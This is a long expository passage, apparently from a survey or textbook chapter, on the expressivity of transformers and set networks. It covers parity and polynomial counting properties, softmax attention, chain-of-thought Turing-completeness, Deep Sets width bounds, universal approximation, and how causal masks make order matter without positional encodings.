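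For a machine that reads a string from left to right, parity is easier than majority. Parity needs only one bit of memory, flipped at every a, while majority needs a running tally that can grow without limit. Pérez and colleagues showed that a transformer without positional encodings or a marker can compute majority but not parity. Parity is a regular language, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise it, and majority is not. What the transformer can compute therefore doesn't follow the usual ranking of languages by the memory they need.

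Their parity proof relies on proportion invariance, so it fails once every string ends with a marker token $. The network can then give "aabb$" and "aaabbb$" different outputs. It still cannot compute parity, for a different reason, but the marker makes a very large class of other properties computable.

### Polynomial conditions on the counts

Sälzer and colleagues proved that an unmasked softmax transformer without positional encodings can decide every semialgebraic counting property. A property is semialgebraic if it combines polynomial inequalities in the token counts, with integer coefficients, using "and", "or" and "not". For example, if a, b and c are the counts of three different letters, then "a > b", "a² ≥ b" and "abc > 10 or a = b³" all qualify. Earlier results covered only linear conditions such as a + b > 2c.

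Their construction needs a way to multiply counts. Attention can average, and a feed-forward block with the ReLU can add, scale and cut off at zero, but neither directly multiplies two counts. The ReLU can, however, multiply a number y between 0 and 1 by a flag v that is either 0 or 1:

```
y · v = max(0, y − (1 − v))
```

If v is 1, the result is y. If v is 0, the result is max(0, y − 1), which is 0.

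Let a and b be the numbers of a's and b's in a string, and let N be its length including the marker. Every token starts with a 1 in the flag for its own type and 0 in the flags for the others. The first attention layer averages the flags, which gives every token the shares a/N, b/N and 1/N. To multiply a/N by b/N, the feed-forward block keeps a/N on the b's and replaces it with 0 on all other tokens. The next attention layer averages these values over all N tokens, which gives ab/N² because b of them hold a/N. Repeating the two steps multiplies the result by further shares.

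Take the property 2a² < n², where n = a + b is the length without the marker. Since n² − 2a² = b² + 2ab − a², the network needs three products. For the string "aab" they come out as follows:

```
                              a     a     b     $     average
share of a, kept on a's      2/4   2/4    0     0     4/16 = a²/N²
share of a, kept on b's       0     0    2/4    0     2/16 = ab/N²
share of b, kept on b's       0     0    1/4    0     1/16 = b²/N²
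```

The last feed-forward block adds these up as 1/16 + 2 · 2/16 − 4/16 = 1/16. The total is positive, so the answer is yes, which is correct because 2 · 4 = 8 is less than 9. For "aaab" the total is (1 + 6 − 9)/25 = −2/25, so the answer is no. The property holds exactly when the share of a's among the letters is below 1/√2, or about 70.7%. Because 1/√2 is irrational, linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients cannot express the property.

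All three products here have two factors, so they share the denominator N². The terms in a condition such as a² ≥ b have different degrees, so the marker's count m = 1 fills in the missing factors. The condition becomes a² − b + 1 > 0 and then a² − b·m + m² > 0. For "aabbb" the total is (4 − 3 + 1)/36, which is correctly positive because 4 ≥ 3.

To combine two conditions, the network computes both side by side in separate coordinates. The smaller of the two results is positive when both conditions hold, and the larger is positive when at least one does. A ReLU block can compute both. To negate a condition p > 0, Sälzer and colleagues use the fact that a polynomial with integer inputs and coefficients takes only integer values, so p > 0 is false exactly when 1 − p > 0. A condition of degree d needs at most d attention layers. Combining conditions adds no attention layers, but the vectors must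 be longer because every product takes its own coordinate.

Every attention layer in this network gives all tokens equal weight, which the softmax can do, so the result holds for softmax transformers.

The construction needs high-precision arithmetic. The final total can be as small as 1/N^d, which is about 3 × 10^−14 for degree 5 and a string of 500 letters. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so rounding would hide a difference this small between terms near 1. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the number of digits required grows only with the logarithm of the length, but this example already needs more digits than 32-bit numbers provide.

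### The converse, and why parity is excluded

Networks with average hard attention, which splits the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score, also cannot compute more than polynomial conditions. Sälzer and colleagues proved that, without positional encodings or a mask, these networks decide exactly the semialgebraic counting properties. Their proof starts from the fact that equal tokens hold equal vectors at every layer, so a query that selects one a selects every a. With the token types a, b and $, a query can select at most seven different sets of tokens, one for each non-empty set of types. Since there are three types of query, each layer has at most 7³ = 343 patterns of attention, however long the string is. Each hidden ReLU unit also has two possible behaviours for each token type, because it either outputs 0 or passes its input through.

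The network thus has a finite number of cases. Within each case, attention only averages over known types of token, so every number in the network is a ratio of two polynomials in the counts. Inequalities between such ratios determine whether a string belongs to the case and whether the final output is positive. Multiplying out the denominators turns these into polynomial inequalities. The property that the network decides therefore holds exactly when the counts satisfy all the inequalities for at least one case.

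Parity has no such description. Consider strings that contain only a's. Any polynomial condition on them depends only on the number of a's, and a polynomial in one variable changes sign only finitely often. Beyond some length, all the polynomials in the list keep their signs, so the network gives the same answer for every longer string of a's, but parity changes with each added a. The limit on sign changes is also why Minsky and Papert's perceptrons can compute parity only with features that depend on every position.

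The argument rules out any property of a single count that keeps switching between true and false as the count grows, such as "the number of a's is a multiple of 3" or "the number of a's is prime". It also rules out "the number of a's is a perfect square", although "the number of a's is the square of the number of b's" is a simple polynomial condition.

This obstacle exists only when one network must handle strings of every length. For strings of up to ten letters, parity is the condition "a = 0 or a = 2 or ... or a = 10", which is a combination of linear inequalities, so a single attention layer is enough to compute it. This construction needs more hidden units as the maximum length grows.

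### Softmax attention goes further, but not as far as parity

The softmax gives every token some weight, so the converse does not apply to it. Softmax networks can in fact decide properties that no polynomial condition with whole-number coefficients describes, and one attention head is enough to show it. Let every a have score 1 and value 1, and let every other token have score 0 and value −1. The marker then receives

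```
(e·a − b − 1) / (e·a + b + 1)        with e ≈ 2.718
```

which is positive when e·a > b + 1. This network accepts "aabbbb", because 5.44 is greater than 5, and rejects "aabbbbb", because 5.44 is less than 6. On long strings with a fixed ratio of b's to a's, a combination of polynomial inequalities can switch its answer only at a ratio that solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The number e solves no such equation.

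With a second layer, a share can appear in an exponent. If the first layer computes the share β of b's, the second can use β as the score of every a and 0 as the score of every other token. With value 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c and the marker, the network tests whether a·e^β > c + 1. No combination of polynomial inequalities can express this condition, even with arbitrary real coefficients. Sälzer and colleagues list as an open question whether softmax transformers with a causal mask can compute properties that are not semialgebraic. These two examples suggest that they can, because the marker at the end can attend to every token even under a causal mask.

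An unmasked softmax network still cannot compute parity, whatever its weights. On a string of k a's followed by the marker, equal tokens hold equal vectors, so the whole network reduces to one fixed formula in k. The formula can be written with addition, multiplication and the exponential function, which are enough to express division, square roots and the ReLU. By a theorem of mathematical logic, any set of real numbers that such a formula describes consists of finitely many points and intervals, a property known as o-minimality. The values of k that the network accepts therefore cannot be exactly the even numbers. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theorem for a related purpose.

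There is no known description of the exact class of properties that these softmax networks decide. It is also not known whether softmax attention can reproduce everything that average hard attention computes once order matters. Sälzer and colleagues call this a major open problem, although their theorem settles it for counting properties without positional encodings.

What a transformer can compute also depends on whether its weights must be rational. Dooley and colleagues show that a transformer can decide whether the share of 1s in a string is below Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a particular universal computer halts when its program consists of random bits. No algorithm can compute Ω to arbitrary precision, but the transformer only has to compare an average with a stored weight, whose infinitely many digits no computer could have supplied. A transformer with rational weights cannot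 decide this property.

### What trained networks learned

Sälzer and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained softmax encoders (unmasked transformers) without positional encodings to recognize the property b ≤ a^k, for k from 1 to 5. They used 500,000 training strings of up to 500 letters, and half of the strings had the property. They tried one to five layers and one, two or four heads, and reported the best model for each k.

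```
property     accuracy up to length 500    accuracy at lengths 501 to 1,000
b ≤ a                 0.99                            0.95
b ≤ a²                0.99                            0.94
b ≤ a³                0.99                            0.96
b ≤ a⁴                0.99                            0.97
b ≤ a⁵                0.99                            0.96
```

The models learned all five properties and mostly still recognized them on longer strings. Sälzer and colleagues conclude that nonlinear counting properties are efficiently learnable. The results for higher powers are weak evidence, because those properties barely differ from linear ones at these lengths. For example, a string of 501 to 1,000 letters satisfies b ≤ a⁵ exactly when it contains at least four a's. The case k = 2 is a better test, because the number of a's required rises from 22 at length 500 to 32 at length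 1,000. Accuracy on longer strings was 0.94 for k = 2 and 0.95 for k = 1, which is plain counting, so most of the drop on longer strings is not due to the polynomials.

A second experiment used strings with m a's, then n b's, then m^i·n^j c's, for five choices of i and j. Accuracy was again 0.99 up to length 500. On longer strings it ranged from 0.85, at i = j = 3, to 0.99. For i = j = 3, only 16 strings of up to 500 letters have the property, and only seven of the longer ones do, so the model could have memorised the positive examples. The task also formally requires the letters to be in order, which a network without positional encodings cannot check. Its high accuracy therefore implies that few of the negative examples were reorderings of positive ones.

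### Parity with positional encodings

Transformers with positional encodings can compute parity, but Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no transformer with a single attention layer can do so for strings of every length, even if its encoding may change with the length of the string.

The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of positions at which changing the letter would change the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. For parity it equals the length n, because changing any letter changes the answer. For majority on two letters it grows only like √n, because a single change affects the answer only when the string is nearly balanced. At length 100, it is 100 for parity and about 8 for majority.

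In a one-layer network, each coordinate of the last token's attention output is a ratio of two linear functions of the input letters. The network's answer therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A 2014 theorem by Daniel Kane limits how often changing one letter can flip the sign of such a polynomial, so the network's average sensitivity is at most √n times a power of log n. This is too low to compute parity on long strings.

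Kozachinskiy and colleagues also built a four-layer softmax network that does compute parity, with or without a causal mask. Its positional encoding includes the number (−1)^i at position i. If a string contains 37 ones, the network puts nearly all its attention on position 37 and copies the −1 stored there. The encoding thus marks each position as odd or even, which a finite list of polynomials could not do.

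Finding the right position takes three layers and works only if the number of ones is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of the length. The extra layer at the start removes this restriction by splitting the string into an even number of interleaved parts and adding a single one to each, so that every part has at least 1 but not too many. Because the number of added ones is even, the parity of the whole string stays the same. The network then computes the parity of all the parts in parallel and combines the results.

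Earlier constructions needed only two or three layers but relied on hard attention, on a position encoding that depends on the total length, or on every token attending to the whole string. The four-layer network needs none of these, but it would still be hard to run because one entry of its encoding grows like i^10 at position i. That entry reaches 10^30 at position 1,000 and exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number soon after position 7,000.

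Training may not find a network that computes a property, even if one exists. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* reports that parity is extremely difficult to train to high accuracy, while majority is easy. It cites the hypothesis that sensitivity is the cause.

Dooley and colleagues prove that even with positional encodings, a transformer architecture cannot always compute every counting property. Its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way by changing its weights, grows no faster than n⁴ for strings of length n. The number of orbits (sets of strings that are reorderings of one another) grows like n⁵ for six token types. For long enough strings, some counting properties over six types therefore cannot be computed with any weights, even if the weights and encoding can change with length. For two token types, however, a single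 trained network computes every counting property at every length, given a suitable encoding for each property. The results do not settle the cases of three, four and five types.

### No algorithm can check a two-layer network

The polynomial theorem has a consequence for verifying transformers. Sälzer and colleagues proved that no program can always correctly determine from a network's weights whether the network accepts at least one string, even for unmasked networks with two attention layers and no positional encodings.

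The proof uses the negative solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which says that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, whether some choice of whole numbers makes it zero. Given such a polynomial, one can build a transformer that accepts a string exactly when its token counts are a solution. A program that could tell whether a transformer accepts any string at all would therefore solve Hilbert's problem.

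Built directly, this transformer would need as many attention layers as the polynomial's degree. Extra token types bring the number down to two. Take the equation x³ = y² + 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. It is equivalent to four equations of degree at most 2:

```
u = x²      v = u·x      t = y²      v = t + 2
```

The network checks all four conditions in parallel on strings of x's, y's, u's, v's and t's. It accepts, for example, any string with 3 x's, 5 y's, 9 u's, 27 v's and 25 t's. A network with only one layer of average hard attention can check only linear conditions, so a classical algorithm can decide whether it accepts at least one string. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether this is decidable for a single softmax layer. The question is also decidable if the strings have a maximum length, because an algorithm can then try every combination of counts.

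Sälzer and colleagues use the same method to construct, for each recursively enumerable counting property, a two-layer network that checks it. A counting property is recursively enumerable if some program eventually answers yes on every string that has it, though the program may run forever on the others. A string has the property exactly when the network accepts it with some sequence of extra tokens appended. An outside program has to search for those tokens.

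### Letting the network write intermediate tokens

A language model can produce the extra tokens itself through a chain of thought, in which it writes a token, adds it to its input, and runs again until it writes a token that gives its answer. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers without positional encodings can use a chain of thought to recognise every recursively enumerable counting property, including parity and primality.

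In the proof, the transformer simulates a counter machine, a simple computer that stores a few whole numbers, adds fixed amounts to them and tests whether they are zero. Counter machines can do everything that ordinary computers can, given enough time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token naming the instruction carried out. It can work out the current values of the counters from how often each instruction token occurs, so it never has to store them. The last token shows which state the machine is in.

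For parity, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from the number of a's. Let t be the token for "subtract 2". On the input "aaba", which has three a's, the chain runs as follows:

```
tokens written so far    a's minus 2 × t's    next step
(none)                          3             positive: write t
t                               1             positive: write t
t t                            −1             no rule applies: reject
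```

With four a's, the remainders would be 4, 2 and 0, and the network would accept at 0. Each step only compares totals, which is a linear condition, and token order has no effect. No single pass could determine parity at all lengths, but a chain of these easy comparisons can, using about half as many steps as there are a's. For other properties the chain can be far longer.

Jiang and colleagues assume a causal mask, attention scores that grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, and some hidden units that jump from 0 to 1. The idea does not depend on the mask, since the network predicts the next token at the last position, which can attend to every earlier token.

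They also trained transformers from scratch on inputs of 1 to 100 letters and tested them on inputs of up to 300. Five tasks used numbers written as repeated letters, including whether a number is prime and whether one number is the product of two others. Without positional encodings, accuracy at lengths 201 to 300 was at least 99.7% on every task. When the same numbers were written in binary, where the order of the digits matters, models without positional encodings scored between 64% and 95% at the training lengths and below 1% on longer inputs.

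## Real-valued tokens: separating sets and approximating functions

With a finite vocabulary, token counts describe everything about an input except its order. But many inputs, such as points from a laser scanner or temperatures from a thermometer, have no finite vocabulary. Their tokens can take any real values, and two tokens are almost never exactly equal.

A network design that can separate any two different multisets may still fail at approximation. Approximating an order-free function requires a single setting of the weights that comes close to the function on all inputs at once.

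### The Deep Sets form

*Deep Sets* proposed computing an order-free function of tokens x_1 to x_n as

```
f(X) = ρ( φ(x_1) + φ(x_2) + ... + φ(x_n) )
```

Here φ is any function, not just an activation, that turns one token into a list of N numbers. The network adds the n lists entry by entry, and a function ρ turns the total into the answer. In practice φ and ρ are ordinary neural networks. The answer cannot depend on token order, but it is less obvious that every continuous order-free function of n numbers can take this form.

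If φ(x) = x, the total is just the sum of the tokens, and {1, 4} and {2, 3} collide:

```
tokens     sum     sum of squares
{1, 4}      5       1 + 16 = 17
{2, 3}      5       4 +  9 = 13
```

Adding a second entry, so that φ(x) = (x, x²), separates {1, 4} from {2, 3}, and also separates every other pair of distinct two-token multisets. If the tokens sum to s and their squares sum to q, their product is (s² − q)/2, so they are the roots of t² − st + (s² − q)/2. This polynomial is t² − 5t + 4 for {1, 4} and t² − 5t + 6 for {2, 3}.

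For n real-valued tokens, the sums of their first through nth powers determine all the coefficients of the polynomial whose roots are the tokens. Without the sum of nth powers, the constant term is undetermined. For example, the earlier inputs 0, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 6 are the roots of t³ − 9t² + 20t and t³ − 9t² + 20t − 12. These polynomials differ only in the constant term, and the inputs' sums of cubes, 189 and 225, also differ.

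When the total determines the tokens, ρ can recover them and apply f. The roots of a polynomial change continuously with its coefficients, so ρ is continuous and a neural network can approximate it.

The original proof used n + 1 entries, one of which only counted the tokens. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, showed that n entries are enough for sets of any size up to n. One way to handle smaller sets is to pad them. If all tokens lie between 0 and 1, entry q can be x^q − (−1)^q. Its sum over the tokens then equals, up to a constant, the qth power sum of the set padded to n tokens with copies of −1.

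Power sums would be a poor design for large sets. With 100 tokens, a token of 0.5 adds only about 10^−30 to the last entry. The proof shows that suitable functions exist, and training may find better ones.

### How long the summed vector must be

In theory, a single entry can store any set of items drawn from a list. *Deep Sets* does this by giving the c-th item the code 4^−c and adding the codes, much as the codes 1, 10 and 100 stored the counts of three token types in one number. Wagstaff and colleagues point out that no real computer could use this code. A list of all greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels would have 2^524,288 items, and even the thousandth would change the total by only 4^−1000.

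Such codes jump between neighbouring values, but neural networks with the usual activations compute continuous functions. If φ is continuous and has one entry, the total φ(x) + φ(y) cannot separate all pairs of numbers. The pair {1, 4} can be moved continuously to {2, 3} along two routes that have no other pair in common. If the total differs at the two ends, it must pass the halfway value on both routes, so two different pairs have the same total. If it does not differ, {1, 4} and {2, 3} themselves have the same total.

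Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) proved the general result in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*. If the summed vector has fewer than n entries, some continuous order-free functions of n numbers, such as the maximum, have no exact Deep Sets form with continuous φ and ρ.

The proof first shows that computing the maximum requires a different total for every multiset. Suppose {1, 4} and {2, 4} had the same total. Cancelling φ(4) leaves φ(1) = φ(2), so {0, 1} and {0, 2} would have the same total too, although their maxima are 1 and 2. In general, if two sets have equal totals, their maxima agree. Replacing both maxima with the same very small number keeps the totals equal, so the next-largest tokens agree, and so on down the list. (The published proof removes the maximum without replacing it, which needs the same φ and ρ to work for smaller sets.)

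The second half of the proof uses topology. Lists of n numbers in increasing order fill an n-dimensional region. The total would have to map this region continuously into a space of fewer dimensions without sending two different points to the same place, and no such map exists.

This theorem concerns exact computation, but a single entry is enough to approximate the maximum. With φ(x) = e^(ax) and ρ(y) = ln(y)/a for a large number a, the result is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most ln(n)/a, which is 0.023 for ten tokens and a = 100.

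Other functions are hard even to approximate. For two numbers x and y between −1 and 1, let the target be |x − y| − 1. It ranges from −1, when the numbers are equal, to 1, for the pair {−1, 1}, so a constant output of 0 has an error of at most 1. No one-entry sum has a smaller maximum error. Since φ is continuous, some u between −1 and 1 has φ(u) halfway between φ(−1) and φ(1). The totals for {u, u} and {−1, 1} are then equal, so the network's output is the same for both, although their targets are −1 and 1. Its error is therefore at least 1 on one of them.

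Wagstaff and colleagues proved the same for every n. Their target function takes the largest token, subtracts the second largest, adds the third and so on, and subtracts 1 if n is even. If the sum has fewer than n entries, the network's worst-case error is no better than that of a constant function. Yet for every pair of multisets, some network with a one-entry sum separates them, because the number of entries doesn't affect which pairs these networks can separate.

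The bound is less strict in practice. Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the median of a set, averaging each result over 500 runs. The error fell as they lengthened the summed vector, then stopped improving at a length that grew roughly in proportion to the set size but stayed below it. They suggest that the networks had learned to estimate the median for the particular distributions used in training, which requires less information than computing it for arbitrary sets.

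### Tokens with several coordinates

If each token is a vector, power sums of the separate coordinates are not enough to tell all sets apart. The sets {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)} have the same first coordinates, 0 and 1, and the same second coordinates, so these sums are equal. Telling the sets apart requires a mixed term, such as the sum over the points of the product of the two coordinates, which is 1 for the first set and 0 for the second.

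Using all mixed products up to degree n takes C(n + d, d) − 1 entries for n tokens with d coordinates each. Tabaghi and Wang (2023) proved in *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* that this many entries are enough to compute every continuous order-free function exactly. The number grows very quickly when n and d are both large, reaching about 10^59 for 100 tokens with 100 coordinates each.

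They also found a much shorter sum, with 2dn entries, for tokens that a continuous function can label with distinct numbers, such as vectors stored to a fixed number of digits. The sum encodes each of the d coordinates separately. It treats each token's label and coordinate as one complex number and takes n power sums of these numbers, which need 2n real entries. Matching labels then identify the coordinates that belong to the same token.

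*Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) gave results without labels. It reduced the known width requirement from exponential to polynomial in n and d. It also showed that a linear layer followed by powers needs more than nd entries, although the input contains only nd numbers.

*Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (Siegel, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2dn + 1 entries are enough for approximation. The proof divides space into small cells and counts the tokens in each. It first stores these counts as the digits of one large number, like the code 1, 10, 100, and then replaces this discontinuous code with continuous networks.

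From the other side, *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (2026) gives a lower bound of d(n − 1). This is one less than the exact answer when d = 1, so the bound is not quite the best possible. For 100 points in three dimensions, the results compare as follows:

```
entries in the sum
    297      fewer than this cannot approximate every function
    300      numbers in the input
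    600      enough for exact computation, if the tokens can be labelled
    601      enough for approximation
176,850      enough for exact computation with mixed products
```

Janossy pooling generalises the Deep Sets form by applying φ to every ordered group of k tokens and adding the results. Deep Sets is the case k = 1, and Wagstaff and colleagues describe attention as a variant of k = 2, because it compares tokens in pairs. For 100 points in three dimensions, moving to k = 2 lowers the minimum length of the summed vector from 297 entries to 9. The proof therefore no longer rules out a short vector, though 9 entries are not guaranteed to be enough.

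The length of the sum is a poor guide to the size of the networks φ and ρ. Siegel and colleagues measured the total number of weights needed for an error of ε. If the target changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs, Deep Sets needs roughly (1/ε)^(nd/2) weights, the same rate as an ordinary network with no built-in symmetry. For ten tokens with three coordinates each, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 2^15, or 32,768. They proved the same rate for transformers and concluded that built-in symmetry probably helps by making training easier and reducing the data needed.

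### Universality for transformers

A network design is universal for a class of functions if it can approximate any function in the class as closely as desired, given suitable weights. For inputs of a fixed length n, the Deep Sets form is enough to show that transformers without positional encodings are universal for continuous equivariant functions on a bounded region.

In the first layer, W_V is zero, so attention has no effect, and the feed-forward block computes φ for each token. In the second layer, all scores are equal, so attention gives every token the average of φ over the input. With n fixed, the average contains the same information as the sum. The second feed-forward block then computes each token's output from that token's vector and the average. This is enough, because an equivariant function's output for a token depends only on that token and the multiset of all tokens.

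This construction uses only one working attention layer, but it needs long token vectors and wide feed-forward blocks. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) survey this and other approaches in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* One result uses a single attention layer with one head and low-rank weight matrices. Another uses two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks.

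Yun and colleagues instead fixed the width and let the depth grow. They proved that blocks with two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units are enough to approximate every continuous equivariant function that is zero outside a bounded region. These widths do not depend on n or d. The proof assumes a fixed n and leaves out layer normalisation. It measures error as an average over the input space, which allows large errors on a small part of it.

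The construction first uses feed-forward blocks to round each coordinate to a grid, then attention layers to give every token a number that identifies the whole input, and finally more feed-forward blocks to map that number to the right output.

The attention stage shifts some tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a head's query is x_i − b, its keys and values are the tokens themselves, and it gives all its weight to the highest score. It then returns the largest token if x_i is above b and the smallest if x_i is below b. Subtracting a second head with a slightly larger threshold b′ gives the largest token minus the smallest when x_i is between b and b′, and zero otherwise. The network can therefore raise one grid value at a time. A softmax with large scores approximates this behaviour.

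With a grid of width 0.1, the network goes through the grid values in increasing order and raises each matching token by ten times the current gap between the largest and smallest tokens. A last layer then adds 1,000 times the largest result to every token:

```
tokens         after the shifts      after the last layer
0.1, 0.4         3.1,  27.4          27,403.1   27,427.4
0.2, 0.3         1.2,   9.3           9,301.2    9,309.3
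```

In the top row, the token 0.1 rises by 10 × 0.3 to 3.1, and then 0.4 rises by 10 × 2.7 to 27.4. Every token ends with a number unique to that token and its multiset, so a feed-forward block can map that number to any output.

The method fails when tokens repeat. For the input 0.4, 0.4, the gap is zero and neither token moves, so the construction sets the output to zero for every rounded input that contains a repeat. Such inputs become rare as the grid gets finer, so they add little to the average error. With a finite vocabulary, as in text, there are only finitely many inputs of length n. Together they have zero volume, so the theorem alone doesn't bound the error on any of them.

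The number of blocks is on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn)/n!, where δ is the grid width. For ten tokens and δ = 0.1, this is about 28,000 with one coordinate per token and about 3 × 10^24 with three. Yun and colleagues argue that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because the network must store a separate value for every grid cell, up to reordering. Symmetry reduces the number of blocks by a factor of n!, but this factor does not change as ε shrinks, which is why Siegel and colleagues find no difference in the rate.

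Abbasi and Hooshmand stress that universality results often prove only that suitable weights exist and leave open whether training finds them and how much data it needs.

### Equal separation, unequal approximation

Wagstaff's one-entry networks fail because their sum has too few entries. In *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks*, Pacini and colleagues found failures that persist at any width. They compared three kinds of network, each with n numbers as input, one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation. All three separate every pair of inputs that are not reorderings of each other. In the table, s is the sum of the tokens and g is any continuous function.

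```
each hidden unit receives          functions it can approximate
one token                          g(x_1) + ... + g(x_n)
one token and the sum s            g(x_1, s) + ... + g(x_n, s)
all tokens, one unit per ordering  every continuous order-free function
```

In contrast to the Deep Sets form, the output here is a plain weighted sum of the hidden units, with no further network ρ.

The one-token design cannot approximate (x + y)², even for two tokens. Any function F(x, y) = g(x) + g(y) satisfies F(0, 1) + F(1, 0) = F(0, 0) + F(1, 1). For the target, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. The errors at these four points must therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one is 1/2 or more. If the hidden units also receive s = x + y, the network can approximate the target by taking g to be s²/2.

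The design with s fails on the product of four tokens. To show this, Pacini and colleagues use changes to the input that leave some terms of the sum untouched. Raising token 2 and lowering token 4 by the same amount changes neither x_1 nor s, so the term g(x_1, s) stays the same, and taking the difference between the outputs before and after removes it. Similar moves remove the other terms:

```
term removed     tokens that move
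g(x_1, s)        2 up, 4 down
g(x_2, s)        3 up, 4 down
g(x_3, s)        4 up, 2 down
g(x_4, s)        1 up, 2 down
```

Taking all four differences in succession gives exactly 0 for any function this design can compute. With moves of size 1, it gives 2 for the product x_1x_2x_3x_4. The calculation combines 16 outputs with plus and minus signs, so the network's error must be at least 2/16 = 1/8 at one of these inputs. (Pacini and colleagues use derivatives in place of differences.)

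The formula for the product in terms of power sums shows what is missing. Let q, c and r be the sums of squares, cubes and fourth powers:

```
x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4 = ( s⁴ − 6 s²q + 3 q² + 8 s c − 6 r ) / 24
```

The network can produce s²q, because it is the sum of s²x_i² over the tokens, but not q², which is a product of two sums over the tokens. A second hidden layer could receive q and square it.

Pacini and colleagues give the product as their counterexample for every n above 2, but it fails for n = 3 because the product of three tokens equals (s³ − 3sq + 2c)/6, which has the required form. Their conclusion still holds for n = 3, since their proof of that case uses a different polynomial with much higher exponents. The difference argument also rules out (x − y)²(y − z)²(z − x)², for example.

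They also prove a positive result that depends on the symmetry group. If every reordering that fixes one hidden unit fixes them all, so that these reorderings form a normal subgroup, then a wide enough single hidden layer can approximate every continuous function that respects the network's separation classes. Cyclic shifts of a sequence always meet this condition within a set of units that the shifts carry into one another. Any two shifts give the same result in either order, so a shift that fixes one unit fixes them all. The result therefore covers ordinary circular convolutions, which apply the same weights at every shift.

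For reorderings of three or more tokens, however, the condition fails with one hidden unit per token, because a reordering can leave unit 1 in place while swapping units 2 and 3. For five or more tokens, S_n has only three normal subgroups, which give one, two or n! hidden units per feature. With one or two units, the hidden layer receives only the sum of the tokens, which does not separate all multisets. With n! units, the network is universal but impractically large.

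A design that does not meet the condition can still succeed, and Pacini and colleagues give an example. With one unit per token, however, the difference argument proves directly that the design fails.

Their analysis covers only one hidden layer, and adding layers can remove the failure. They cite an earlier proof that one more hidden layer makes the design with s universal. In the follow-up, *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, Pacini and colleagues prove that adding a fully connected readout, which plays the role of ρ, lets an invariant network approximate every continuous function that respects its separation classes. Equivariant networks achieve the same result if they are deep enough that the separation classes stop changing, or if they use certain readouts. The two-layer transformer above avoids the failure in a similar way, because its first feed-forward block can compute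 squares before attention averages them, and its second can multiply the averages.

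## Order without positional encodings: causal masks and sliding windows

In a language model with two or more layers, a causal mask is enough to make word order matter, even without positional encodings. A context window that slides along a long text also makes order matter, because the order of the tokens determines which ones have dropped out of the window.

### Which reorderings survive a mask

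A mask adds a matrix M of zeros and minus infinities to the attention scores. The equivariance proof goes through for a particular permutation P whenever PMPᵀ = M. A reordering σ therefore survives the mask if it leaves the pattern of allowed pairs unchanged:

```
M_σ(i)σ(j) = M_ij    for all positions i and j
```

For every such reordering, T(PX) = P T(X) holds at any depth and with any weights, as long as every layer uses the same mask. The number of survivors varies a lot from mask to mask:

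```
mask on n tokens                                        surviving reorderings
none                                                    n!
first m tokens attend to one another, the rest causal   m!
each token attends to itself and its neighbours         2 (identity, full reversal)
causal                                                  1 (identity)
```

Under a causal mask, position i can attend to exactly i positions. A reordering that preserves the mask must send each position to one that can attend to the same number of positions. This number is different for every position, so the only such reordering leaves every token in place.

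This rule is about the whole output matrix, and a single row of the output can keep more symmetry than the matrix does.

### One causal layer and two

In a single causal layer, output i depends on token i and on which tokens came before it, but not on their order. In a model with one such layer, reordering the earlier tokens therefore doesn't change the output at the last position, just as it wouldn't without the mask.

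*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains the effect of a second layer by comparing the inputs (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). We can work through this comparison numerically using the three-token example from the equivariance proof. Let a, b and c be the tokens 0, 1 and 2, and let the first layer be the same attention head, now with a causal mask. The second layer gives equal weight to every position it can attend to.

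```
input      outputs of layer 1       last output of layer 2
a b c      0      4.67    12        (0 + 4.67 + 12)/3 = 5.56
b a c      7      3.5     12        (7 + 3.5 + 12)/3  = 7.5
```

After one layer, the last output is 12 for both inputs, but b's vector differs between them. In the first input, b attends to a and itself and gets 4.67. In the second, b comes first, so it attends only to itself and gets 7. The second layer averages over these vectors, so its last output differs between the two inputs.

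Irie's figure shows the context of each position as a set, which leads to two small errors about one-layer models. Irie writes in the caption that, from the second token on, these models cannot tell the two inputs apart. But the second outputs are 4.67 and 3.5, because the query comes from the newest token, which differs between the inputs. Irie also writes that the last output is the same for any permutation. This is true only if the last token stays in place, since the order (c, b, a) gives a last output of 7 instead of 12.

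More generally, the vector at position i after one layer can record the token there and each token type's share of the text so far. If the text begins with a marker token, these shares determine the counts, which add up to i. Each vector then contains a token and its position, such as (b, 1), (a, 2) or (c, 3). An unordered collection of these pairs determines the whole string, so the second layer can ignore the order of its inputs without losing the order of the tokens.

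### Does this hold for every model?

Irie calls a model "fully position-sensitive" if two inputs that differ at position i always give different outputs at position i and at every later position. Irie says that multi-layer causal transformers have this property, and supports the claim with the figure instead of a proof.

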